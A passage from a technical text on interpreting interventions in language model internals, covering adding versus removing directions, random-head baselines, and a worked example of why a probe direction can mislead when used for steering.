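Adding a direction also tests something different from removing it. If adding it produces a behaviour, the direction is sufficient under those conditions, but the model may normally produce the behaviour in another way. If removing it stops the behaviour, either the direction was necessary or the edit damaged something else. Zou and colleagues searched separately for 32 gate heads that could switch reports on and 32 that could switch them off, and only 16 to 18 heads were in both groups.

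The choice of comparison can also change the conclusion. Gandikota and Bau report that redirecting 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35, excluding their chosen set, succeeded 14.6 per cent of the time. When they instead drew the random heads from the lower-scoring half of all heads, redirecting them succeeded 38.6 per cent of the time. The chosen heads still did much better, but with this comparison we can no longer conclude that other heads have no effect.

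Failed interventions are harder still to interpret. The edit may be too weak or at the wrong depth, like Haim and McNamee's changes to the last token in early layers. Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once before they saw a useful effect. A direction that works well for reading a property may also work poorly for changing it. Suppose an activation is $a\,(1,0) + b\,(0.6,0.8)$, where *a* and *b* are the strengths of two properties. A probe that takes the dot product with (1, −0.75) recovers *a* exactly, whatever *b* is. Raising *a* by 1 without changing *b* requires adding (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction (1, −0.75) instead raises *a* by 1.56 and lowers *b* by 0.94. If both properties push the output the same way, much of the effect cancels, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the property.
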